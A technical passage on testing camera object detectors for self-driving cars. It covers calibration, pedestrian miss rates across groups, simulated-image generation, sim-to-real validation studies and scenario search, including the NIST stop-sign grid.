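The result also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) cautions that such scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true objects and counted an event as a success if the car avoided at-fault collisions, stalling, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules. One planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in 56.8%. A detector test with the second planner would include many failures that the detector did not cause.

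A team that has the vehicle's own planner can use a planner-centred score to pick out errors worth examining. For choosing between detectors, distance-weighted average precision is simpler and better supported by evidence.

### Calibrating the confidence score

The same confidence threshold can mean different things in different detectors, as the defaults for D-FINE-seg and YOLO26 showed. To calibrate a detector, engineers first run it on labelled images, group its boxes by score, and count how many in each group are correct. If 600 of 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.75 are correct, the detector is overconfident in that range, whereas 900 correct boxes would make it underconfident.

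The engineers then fit a curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of correct boxes, so in the first case a score of 0.75 becomes 0.60. If the curve always rises, the boxes of a class stay in the same order and the AP for that class does not change.

A calibration curve is valid only for images like those used to fit it. Scores calibrated on clear days may be too high in fog, and scores calibrated on real photographs may be wrong for simulated ones. Calibration also covers only the boxes the detector returns, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss half the pedestrians.

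*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measures how the share of missed pedestrians changes with the threshold. It uses 194,909 labelled pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall, from 31 European cities. The table shows some of the detectors tested.

| Detector | Missed at threshold 0.25 | Missed at 0.50 | Missed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN, trained for pedestrians | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
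| MGAN, trained for pedestrians | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| YOLOv12-S, trained on COCO | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |

At a threshold of 0.25, MGAN misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the COCO-trained YOLOv12-S, but at 0.75 it misses fewer. Fine-tuning YOLOv12-S also looks harmful at the two lower thresholds and helpful at the highest. The table shows that comparing detectors at a single fixed threshold can be misleading, but it cannot show which detector is best calibrated because it leaves out false alarms.

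A fairer method is to set each detector's threshold so that they all produce the same number of false alarms, and then compare their misses. The best threshold can differ widely between detectors. The two that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested had their lowest average PKL at thresholds of 0.55 and 0.15. Vassilev and colleagues use 0.75 in their stop-sign rule but say that it is not a universal safety benchmark.

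### Who the detector misses

A detector can meet an overall limit and still miss some groups of people much more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on street images in which they had labelled pedestrians by age and gender. They left out people less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. In the 2024 revision, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. YOLOX, the type of network Autoware uses, missed 42.5% of children and 12.6% of adults.

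The 20-percentage-point difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but the data include only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. Only 68 of the children are in the EuroCity night images. A miss rate of 55% measured on 68 children has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image. A simulator can test this by placing a 1.1-metre child at 27 metres and a 1.7-metre adult at 42 metres, where both have the same height in pixels on the camera described earlier. If the detector misses the child more often than the adult in clear weather, size alone does not explain the difference. Even if size explains it, the child is in as much danger, because the car needs the same distance to stop for either. The pass criterion should therefore compare children and adults at equal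 distances.

Differences by skin tone are much smaller in this study. On average, the detectors miss 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people, which is not a significant difference. But three of the four general-purpose detectors miss light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. These results come from a single American dataset with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

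The detectors miss about 17% of both men and women by day. At night they miss 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference.

The size of a gap also depends on whether a team expresses it as a difference or a ratio. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN misses 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. The difference of 21 points is close to the average for all eight detectors, but Cascade R-CNN is five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. ALFNet has a smaller gap by either measure, missing 53.5% of children and 36.6% of adults, yet it misses twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN. It is therefore better to set a limit on the absolute miss rate for the worst-served group than on the gap.

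Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture and occlusion instead of age or skin tone. At a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than people with bent or open legs. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The differences were similar when only people more than 110 pixels tall were counted.

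When a pedestrian's hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 points for parts of the head. A pedestrian stepping out between parked cars is often side-on to traffic with their legs hidden, so a team should test this case separately and apply the same limits as for a person in full view.

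## Making simulated camera images and checking them against real ones

To test whether a detector can see a child whose legs are hidden, 53 metres away on a wet road, a team needs many images of that scene, each with a correct bounding box and a known distance. The team can render the scene in a game engine, edit real photographs, reconstruct a recorded drive, or generate video with a neural network. Each method introduces its own errors, so if the detector misses the child in a foggy image, the cause may be the fog or the way the software drew it.

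Researchers have mostly used simulated camera images to train detectors. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) from two defence research institutes, says that testing detectors with these images is much less explored, and that conclusions from such tests are only as good as the simulation.

### Rendering scenes in a game engine

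CARLA, the simulator used in the stop-sign tests, is open source and runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. A script loads a town, sets the weather and the height of the sun, places vehicles and pedestrians, and mounts a camera on the ego vehicle. For each frame, the engine then computes which surfaces the camera can see and how the light falls on them.

Bavirisetti, Brobak and colleagues, in *Simulated RGB and LiDAR Image based Training of Object Detection Models*, describe how to collect labelled images this way. Their ego vehicle drove on autopilot, and every five seconds a script saved the camera image, the 3D box of each object in view, and a mask that gave each object its own colour. To turn a 3D box into a 2D one, the script projects its eight corners onto the image:

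horizontal pixel position = image centre + focal length × sideways offset / distance

The vertical position follows the same rule, and the 2D box is the smallest rectangle that contains all eight points. This box is usually too large, because cars and people do not fill the corners of their 3D boxes. Bavirisetti and colleagues found this problem in an earlier CARLA tool and tightened their own boxes.

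A box drawn from the mask fits more closely, but it covers only the visible part of an object. Suppose a parked car hides the lower 55% of a pedestrian whose full box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The visible part is 40 by 45 pixels, so a detection box that fits it perfectly has an IoU of 0.45 with the full box and fails at a threshold of 0.5. COCO's outlines also cover only what is visible, so a team testing a COCO-trained detector should score it against boxes around the visible parts.

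Random traffic can also bias the test. CARLA's library had 25 car models, 7 truck models and 3 cyclist models, so a script that picked vehicles at random produced very few cyclists. Bavirisetti and colleagues fixed this by placing 20 of each type.

Rendered streets tend to be too tidy, with clean surfaces and the same few 3D models repeated. According to the review by Hofmeijer and colleagues, synthetic images also vary less in fine detail than real ones, probably because their textures are simpler.

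These differences can have a large effect on a neural network. Bavirisetti and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on 6,000 CARLA images and tested it on 1,500 photographs from KITTI, a set of driving images recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. The network scored an mAP of 0.078, against 0.703 when trained on 6,000 KITTI images instead. Its AP for pedestrians was 0.037, against 0.497. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports a similar problem for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures.

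Both results come from detectors trained in simulation and tested on real data. A safety test instead uses simulated images to test a detector trained on real ones, and the error in that test could be much smaller.

### Editing real photographs

An edited photograph keeps the real street, lens and clutter and changes only one thing. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that edits photographs of traffic lights in twelve ways.

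The tool gets its ground truth from the labels on the original photograph. Adding snow does not move a traffic light or change its colour, so the correct answer stays the same. If the tool turns a red light green, the correct answer becomes green. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

To change a traffic light's colour, TigAug cuts the light out of the photograph, fills the hole, and shifts the hue to swap red and green. It then turns the light upside down, so that red is still at the top, and blends it back in. To make lights look more distant, it extends the picture at the edges and shrinks the result to the original size. A picture 1,280 pixels wide gains 320 pixels, so a light shrinks to 80% of its size, as if the car were 25% farther away.

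Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, SSD (another one-stage detector) and Faster R-CNN on two datasets of real traffic lights, LISA and Bosch, and then tested them on edited images. The edits cut mAP by 39.8% on average.

| Edits | Correct answer | Average loss of mAP | Most damaging edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | Unchanged | 42.6% | Fog, 50.3% |
| Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | Unchanged | 41.8% | Motion blur, 63.5% |
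| Colour changed; light moved, added, rotated or shrunk | Changes with the edit | 36.5% | Rotation, 63.9% |

Rotation switches traffic lights between upright and sideways orientations. On the California dataset LISA, it cut YOLOv5's mAP from 0.615 to 0.172. This fits the earlier warning that a detector trained on one country's traffic lights may fail in another.

Some of these losses come from unrealistic images. Graduate students checked the edited LISA images and judged an average of 27.9% per type of edit to be unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, overexposure, underexposure, motion blur and shrinking, and between 32% and 56% for the rest. Many of the rejected fog and snow images hid the traffic light so completely that people couldn't see it either. The 50.3% loss in fog therefore overstates the detectors' weakness, while the 63.5% loss from motion blur is more believable. The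 models' losses were smaller when the unnatural images were left out.

TigAug's fog is also too simple. It lays a layer of haze over the whole picture, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the contrast that remains at distance d is about

e^(−3d / visibility)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian keeps 44% of her contrast at 27 metres and 9% at 80 metres. An even layer of haze would reduce contrast equally at both distances, so realistic fog requires an estimate of the distance at every pixel. This information is available in a simulator but not in a photograph.

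Retraining YOLOv5 on images edited with TigAug raised its mAP on edited LISA images by 46.2%, but made little difference on the original ones. The detector had learned to handle TigAug's effects, but it would have to be tested on photographs taken in real rain and fog to find out whether it had also improved in real bad weather.

Other tools insert whole objects into photographs. An object's size has to match its position. With the camera from the earlier examples, a 1.7-metre pedestrian standing 27 metres away must be 105 pixels tall. Hard edges, a missing shadow or light from the wrong side can also make the detector fail, or make the inserted person easier to detect.

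### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Neural rendering builds a 3D model of a real place from recorded images. The original technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to predict the colour and density at any point in the scene from any viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene, uses the network to compute the colour and density at many points along it, and blends the results. Training adjusts the network until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft, coloured blobs, which are usually much faster to draw.

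For driving scenes, the software models vehicles separately from the background, so a tester can move or remove them. The tester can also move the camera a metre to the left, as if the car had driven there. The labels come from the recorded drive and are shifted to match these changes.

Simulated images are best near the route the car drove, because farther away the software has to estimate surfaces that no camera recorded. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) lists changing weather and light, and objects that briefly block the view, as further difficulties. People are also hard to simulate. NeuRAD, a leading method in 2024, treats every moving object as rigid, which suits a car but not a walking pedestrian.

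### Generating video

A generative video model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt or a rough layout, until a plausible scene appears. Some of Nvidia's Cosmos models, released in 2025, turn depth or segmentation images, for example from a simulator, into realistic video. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces lidar data as well as camera images.

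Video generated from a text prompt alone has no ground-truth labels, so it has to be labelled separately. If another detector does the labelling, the test only measures how well the two detectors agree. If the layout comes from a simulator, the simulator's boxes can serve as labels, but only where the generator has drawn what the layout specified. If 50 of 1,000 pedestrian boxes contain no recognisable pedestrian, a perfect detector would score a recall of 95%.

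Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, try to keep generated images close to the scene's layout. They start with drives recorded in two South Korean districts that have a digital twin, a detailed 3D copy of the streets and buildings. For each drive, they find the route in the twin, replace every recorded vehicle with the most similar model from a library, and work out where the sensors were mounted on the car. A diffusion model then redraws the twin's images in a realistic style, guided by the rendered image, the distance to each surface and the class of each pixel.

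The rendered picture matters because a layout shows where an object is but not what it looks like. With too little guidance, a generator may turn one kind of thing into another, an error known as semantic flipping. Training also gives extra weight to distant vehicles, which cover few pixels and would otherwise have little effect.

When trained on the generated images, DETR3D, a camera-based 3D detector, reached 93.18% of the mAP it gets when trained on real images of the districts. That is a good result for training data, but the method rebuilds only cars, buses and trucks, so the result does not apply to pedestrians.

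### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester controls | Source of the true boxes | Typical faults | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | The whole scene | Simulator | Clean textures, repeated models, too little clutter | How does recall change as the sun gets lower? |
| Edited photographs | One effect or object | Labels on the original | Flat fog, visible edges, labels on invisible objects | Does blur cause misses in many different streets? |
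| Neural reconstruction | Camera position and moving objects | Labels on the recording | Smearing away from the route, distorted people | What if the car had been a metre further left here? |
| Generative video | Prompt and layout | Layout, or labelling afterwards | Objects that change, vanish or appear | Which rare scenes are worth staging or recording? |

For the child with hidden legs, a game engine is the best place to start because it can vary her distance and posture exactly. Edited photographs are a useful second check because they put her in front of real backgrounds. A generative model is the weakest choice here because it may get a small, half-hidden figure wrong.

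### Comparing real and simulated results

Measuring the sim-to-real gap requires real images and simulated copies of the same scenes. A team runs the same detector, with the same settings, on both. The simplest method is to compare the two AP scores, but the detector can make different mistakes on each set and still get equal scores. The table shows invented results for 1,000 objects that appear in both sets of images.

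| | Found in real image | Missed in real image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in simulated image | 850 | 20 |
| Missed in simulated image | 70 | 60 |

The detector misses 8% of the objects in the real images and 13% in the simulated ones. Of the 130 misses in simulation, 60 (46%) also occur in the real images, and the other 70 are false failures. Of the 80 real misses, 60 (75%) also occur in simulation and 20 do not. If the two sets of misses were independent, only about 10 objects would be in both, so misses in this simulator help predict real ones. With another simulator, the detector could miss exactly 8% of the objects, as it does in the real images, but miss entirely different objects.

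A team can also check whether the detector's scores put the conditions in the same order on real and simulated images. If the detector scores lower in fog than in rain on real images, it should do so on simulated ones too, even if both simulated scores are too high.

### The TNO study

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran such comparisons at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and reported them in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024). They tested two COCO-trained models, the small YOLOv8n and the large YOLOv8l, on cars, trucks and buses, with a confidence threshold of 0.1 and an IoU threshold of only 0.25. They calculated AP for each image and averaged the results.

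The first comparison used five KITTI drives and the matching scenes in Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates those drives in the Unity game engine. The table gives the scores for YOLOv8l.

| Scene | AP, real | AP, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

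The easiest and hardest scenes are the same in simulation as in the real images, but the three in between are in a different order. The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only five scenes, this is limited evidence, because a random order would match at least this well about 12% of the time. YOLOv8n gives the same order.

Much of the difference in the crowded scene comes from the labels. The simulator labels cars that are almost completely hidden, which the people who labelled KITTI often left out. This helps explain why YOLOv8l finds 88% of the labelled vehicles in the real images but only 68% in the simulated ones. In the real images, 54% of the detector's boxes count as false alarms, against 20% in simulation, partly because the detector finds real cars that have no label. Fokkinga and colleagues removed simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or tall, but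 this did not solve the problem.

The copies were also incomplete. In the forest scene, many objects in the real images were missing from the simulated ones. Both sets of images have 1,413 labelled vehicles, but YOLOv8l returned 2,503 boxes for the real images and 1,591 for the simulated ones.

For their second comparison, Fokkinga and colleagues rebuilt a junction in Eindhoven from aerial images and public 3D models of buildings. They labelled 60 real frames and rendered 1,000 simulated ones for each of four conditions, placing vehicles at random along the simulated lanes.

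| Condition | Real, YOLOv8n | Real, YOLOv8l | Simulated, YOLOv8n | Simulated, YOLOv8l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Daylight and rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night and rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

On real images, darkness alone lowers AP only slightly, but rain at night lowers it by 0.11 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one. In the simulation, darkness causes nearly all of the drop and rain adds nothing to it. A team with only the simulated results would have tried to improve detection on dry nights, when the real detector does almost as well as by day.

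Trucks accounted for part of the overall gap between real and simulated images, because the detectors often missed simulated trucks or mistook them for cars. The detectors also made some of the same mistakes on both kinds of image. They regularly labelled vehicles in the top corners "airplane", an error that makes sense only for a detector with COCO's classes.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to validate a simulator without labelled real images by comparing how the detector's confidence changes with an object's position in the image. The patterns differed in most cases, and the researchers concluded that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulator without real data.

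### The NeRF study

Neural reconstruction makes closer copies than a game engine because it starts from the real images. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested how close the copies are by reconstructing 111 nuScenes drives with NeuRAD and comparing held-out real images with renderings from the same positions. They ran three camera-based 3D detectors, none of them a YOLO.

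Besides mAP, they measured detection agreement. They scored the detections on the rendered images using the detections on the real images as ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. A score of 100 means the detector returned the same objects for both sets of images, whether or not the detections were correct.

| Detector | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Loss | Detection agreement | Loss after fine-tuning on renderings |
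|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 | 27% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 | 24% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 | 17% |

PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but BEVFormer would score far higher on the renderings. The gap between real and rendered results therefore depends on the detector as well as the simulator, so a team cannot validate a simulator once and then use it for every detector.

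Fine-tuning the detectors on rendered images narrowed the gap, but it also lowered PETR's mAP on real images from 38.6 to 35.1. A team that does this must either put the fine-tuned version in the car or accept that the test results describe a different detector from the one it deploys.

These images were also rendered from points along the recorded route, which is easier than rendering from elsewhere. When Lindström and colleagues moved the camera sideways, agreement for a fine-tuned BEVFormer fell from 77.4 to 68.3 at one metre and to 59.5 at two metres. Some of that drop would also occur with real images, because moving the camera brings some objects into view and hides others.

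No real pictures exist for the shifted positions, so the researchers looked for an image-quality score that could indicate a large gap. LPIPS and FID both did well on the recorded route. LPIPS uses features from a neural network to compare a rendering with its real counterpart. FID compares two whole sets of images, so it also works for renderings that have no real counterpart.

The study left out night drives and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving scenes could handle lens flare or water spray, so it provides no evidence about the conditions that most need testing.

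### Two paired studies from 2026

A detector may give the same answer for a real image and a simulated one but rely on different parts of each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. For each image, they search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and map where the changes fall. They then compare the map for a real KITTI image with the map for its synthetic copy.

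The researchers tested copies of real images from ten image generators on three networks, one that steers and two that mark the road area and the lane lines. How closely a generator's images matched the real ones, in appearance or in the network's output, did little to predict how well the maps matched. None of the three networks returns boxes, and the researchers warn that their maps are noisy. But a detector could have the same problem. It might find a simulated pedestrian by her unnaturally sharp outline, and so still find her in simulated fog far too thick for it to find a real person.

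*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers used simulated images to search for mistakes by a system that answers questions about the inside of a car. They then recreated 53 of the simulated scenes in a real vehicle, with real people and objects, and tested the system on photographs of the recreated scenes.

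The system performed the same on the real and simulated versions in 89% of cases. The differences mostly came from a few situations, such as luggage in the back or a driver wearing a seat belt over a black shirt. With only 53 scenes, the true rate of agreement could be below 80%. The inside of a parked car is also much easier to simulate than a street in the rain. The method would work for road scenes too, at least those a team can stage safely with a dummy.

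### False failures and hidden failures

A false failure happens when the detector misses an object only because of how the software drew or labelled it. The dark simulated nights in Eindhoven probably caused many of these. A person should first look at the image. If they can't see the pedestrian either, the image may be useless as a test. (In a real scene, an invisible pedestrian is still a hazard, but the remedy is a lower speed or another sensor.) The team can then show the detector the same simulated pedestrian in clear daylight. If it still misses the pedestrian but finds real people of the same size, the 3D model is probably the cause.

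Failures that the simulator cannot show are more dangerous, because nothing in the results points to them. Motion blur is a good example. Suppose the car turns at 20 degrees per second at night and the camera's exposure lasts 20 milliseconds. With a focal length of 1,663 pixels, the scene shifts during the exposure by

1,663 × 0.349 radians per second × 0.02 seconds ≈ 12 pixels

The pedestrian 80 metres away is only about 10 pixels wide in the full-size image, so the blur is wider than she is. A simulator that renders each frame without motion blur would show her sharply, and the detector might find her every time. The 63.5% loss in the TigAug tests suggests that blur can have a large effect.

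Objects missing from a simulation can also hide failures. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a lidar detector trained on a digital twin of a road. On real data, two thirds of its high-confidence pedestrian boxes were on street clutter that the twin did not contain, so no test inside the twin could have revealed these false alarms.

To look for failures that don't appear in simulation, a team has to start with misses and false alarms from road recordings. It rebuilds those scenes in the simulator and counts how many of the errors recur. If real misses at night disappear in simulation, the team can add blur, sensor noise and glare to the images one at a time until the misses return.

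The sensor model should be based on measurements where possible. *VisionSIM* (2026) is a simulator with settings that can be fitted to recordings from a particular device, including its noise and typical errors. For one lidar, modelling the pulse shape, glare and overlapping signals reduced the distance error by about 1.5 metres. A camera's exposure time and noise can be measured in the same way.

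### Do weak spots carry over?

Many researchers accept that absolute scores do not transfer from simulation to real images, but expect weak spots to. They would not use a recall of 0.80 in simulated fog to predict recall in real fog, but they would treat a sharp drop as the simulated fog thickens as a reason to investigate fog further. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to find difficult conditions quickly and then collecting real images of them. They also cite SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset on which detectors lost accuracy under changing conditions much as they did on the real images of BDD100K.

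The simulated and real results matched less well in the details. Detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images but under clear skies in the simulated SHIFT images. In Eindhoven, darkness alone caused a problem in simulation that in reality occurred only when it was both dark and raining. Fokkinga and colleagues themselves say it remains uncertain whether simulated bad weather is a reliable guide.

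The evidence supports treating weak spots found in simulation as leads to check one by one against real images. Broad differences between scenes, such as an open forest road and a crowded junction, seem to carry over fairly well because they depend on the number, size and overlap of the objects. Effects of light and weather carry over less reliably because they depend on how the simulator models the camera and the air, so a detector that does well in simulated rain should still be tested in real rain.

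### What to record

Other people must be able to repeat a simulated test and judge how far its results apply. Regulators have their own rules on the credibility of simulation, but any team needs at least the following records.

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Image source | Version of the simulator or generator, maps, 3D models, prompts, random seeds |
| Scene | Positions, speeds, weather and light, in physical units where possible |
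| Camera | Resolution, field of view, mounting height, exposure, blur, noise, compression |
| Labels | Smallest box, treatment of hidden objects, full or visible extent |
| Detector | Exact weights, input size, thresholds, and any training on images from the same source |
| Rejected images | How many, who rejected them and why |
| Comparison with reality | Number of pairs, conditions covered, errors in each cell of the object-by-object table |

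Simulation settings should be given in physical units, because a setting such as "fog 50%" means different things in different simulators, whereas a visibility of 100 metres can be compared with a weather report. The rule for rejecting images should be fixed before the detector runs. Otherwise, testers may call an image unrealistic just because the detector failed on it.

The comparison with real images may no longer hold after the detector or simulator is updated. A new version of the detector may respond differently to the same rendering faults, and a simulator update may change the light in every scene. After either update, the team should run the paired images again before relying on new results. If the pairs include only dry days, the results for simulated rain are still untested predictions.

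## Searching simulated conditions for failures

A simulator can show the pedestrian on the wet road in any light, weather, posture and clothing, but no team has time to run every combination. The simplest method is to pick a few values for each condition and run every combination of those values. Other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scene. They usually find failures faster, but the number of failures they find is harder to interpret.

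### A grid of stop-sign scenes

The stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues use a grid. In CARLA, a car drives at a constant 30 mph along a straight road towards a stop sign. Five COCO-trained detectors process its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR.

At each distance from the sign, the software averages the five confidence scores for the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. A scenario passes if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and does not fall below 0.75 again. The car needs about 25.55 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a one-second reaction time. The test is open-loop, because the car does not brake for the sign.

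The first set of scenarios varies five weather and sun settings at three levels each, and the sign's obstruction at four. Cloud, rain and fog are set to 0, 33 or 67% of CARLA's scale. The sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, 23 above it or 57 above it, and in one of three directions. The sign is in full view or has low, moderate or high obstruction. That makes 3⁵ × 4, or 972 scenarios.

A full grid balances every comparison. Each fog level occurs in 324 scenarios, 81 for each degree of obstruction, and those 81 differ only in the other four settings. YOLOv8's average confidence fell as the fog thickened at every degree of obstruction. Its results varied most when thick fog was combined with darkness.

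Vassilev and colleagues then ran 1,056 more scenarios, using CARLA's full range of weather and adding trees, poles, bushes, graffiti and altered signs. The table shows the eight scenarios they describe in detail. The first four are from the original grid.

| Experiment | Weather and light | Sign | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Where it reaches 0.75 and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear, daylight | Partly behind a parked ambulance | About 0 | 13.5 m |
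| 325 | Heavy rain, night | Same ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | Heavy rain, daylight | Same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Rain, fog and cloud, night | Same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Extreme rain, fog, low sun | Partly behind a tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | Clear, high sun | Altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | Clear, sun ahead and below the horizon | Same altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
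| 842 | Thick fog, low sun | Same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All eight fail. In experiment 117, the detectors recognise the sign with enough confidence only when it is about 13.5 metres away. At 30 mph, a car with a reaction time of one second travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake, so it would reach the sign at almost full speed.

In the four ambulance scenarios, rain, fog and darkness delay recognition by only one or two metres compared with clear daylight, and the car covers two metres in 0.15 seconds. The ambulance is therefore the main cause of all four failures. It may delay recognition partly because a parked vehicle can hide more of a sign from far away than from close by, which would also affect a human driver.

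Confidence does not always rise as the sign gets closer. In experiment 325, the average climbs to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, drops to 0.55 three metres closer, and then recovers. With the altered sign in experiment 438, it starts at about 0.65, falls to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, climbs to 0.70 at 22.55 metres and falls again to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. A test at a single distance could pass or fail this sign depending on the distance used.

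Vassilev and colleagues describe Experiment 690 as having intense glare from the sun straight ahead, but they set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the camera. At 25.55 metres, the average was 0.40, the same as under a high sun.

### Two runs with a real car

The NIST team also had a human drive a test vehicle towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. The five detectors processed images from the car's camera.

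In the run at 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12. At 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered at about 7 metres. The car needed only 6 metres to stop at that speed, so it could still have stopped after the recovery, but the run fails because confidence did not stay high. The drop lasted about 3 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds at 10 mph and 1.3 seconds at 5 mph, the speed the driver slowed to during the approach.

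In the run at 25 mph, the average stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance, about 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. While the average was near zero, all five detectors missed the sign. Vassilev and colleagues use disagreement between detectors as a warning of unreliable results, but that warning would not have triggered here. All five detectors were trained on COCO, so they probably share some gaps.

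These runs show that late recognition and sudden drops in confidence also happen with real images. They don't show how well CARLA predicts these failures, because Vassilev and colleagues made only a qualitative comparison. They also don't explain why the slower run went so much better at the same distances.

### Problems with the pass rule

The pass distance stays at 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario, including heavy rain. The NIST team's formula gives a stopping distance of 50.72 metres from 30 mph on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A detector could therefore pass in the rain by recognising the sign about 25 metres too late for a car to stop on such a road. The team reports no simulated results beyond 43.55 metres, which is also short of that stopping distance.

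Averaging the detectors' scores can also mislead. If four detectors give the sign a score of 0.95 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.76 and the scenario passes, although the fifth might be the one in the car. If all five give it 0.70, the scenario fails, although each score is high enough to count as a detection in many driving systems. The average also combines uncalibrated scores. A team choosing a detector should apply the rule to each one separately.

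Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one class of object. A stop sign is flat, stands still and always has the same shape and colours, so the conditions that make a detector miss it may differ from those that make it miss a child in dark clothes. They also report that a significant portion of the scenarios passed, but they don't give a number.

### More levels, or better-placed samples

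Three levels per setting leave wide gaps. In the first grid, the sun jumps from below the horizon to 23 degrees above it, which skips the low sun that dazzles drivers. But adding levels to a full grid quickly becomes too expensive. With ten levels instead of three for each of the five settings, the number of scenarios rises from 972 to

10⁵ × 4 = 400,000

If each run takes 10 seconds, the time on one computer rises from less than three hours to 46 days. A sixth setting with ten levels would raise it to 463 days. Vassilev and colleagues describe this growth as the main limitation of their design and suggest random sampling or a guided search instead.

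Latin hypercube sampling tests more values of each setting in a fixed number of runs. For 100 runs, the software divides the range of each setting into 100 slices and uses every slice exactly once, in random combinations. Fog and sun height then each take 100 different values instead of three. However, no two scenes differ in only one setting, so engineers need a statistical model to separate the effects.

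*ALLUDE* (2026), a study of patterns designed to fool detectors, uses a version of this method for settings that are categories, such as types of weather. It picks 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of scene, camera path, weather, detector and attack method in CARLA. In 14 of the 100, the detector could not find the object even without a pattern on it, because of the weather and the camera's path. (Engineers can also use pairwise selection, as the SMIRK team did, which covers every pair of settings but not every combination.)

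Matched pairs are still the clearest way to test a single condition. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests how well several YOLO models detect simulated drones, showing each scene once in clear weather and once in bad weather. On average, every kind of bad weather made the models worse, mostly because they missed more drones rather than raising more false alarms. The result may not hold for pedestrians, since drones are small and fly, but it suggests that a search in bad weather should look for misses first.

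### Raising the fog until the output changes

A grid measures performance at fixed levels of fog. An engineer may instead want to know how much fog the detector can tolerate. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, start with an ordinary photograph and add an artificial effect in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output changes. They define

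first-failure coefficient = the lowest strength, from 0 to 1, at which the output differs from the output on the original photograph

The output counts as different if the class changes or the new box overlaps the old one by less than a set amount. If a detector keeps its box around a car up to a fog strength of 57.5% and loses it at 60%, the coefficient for that photograph is 0.60. The detector's score is the average coefficient over all the photographs.

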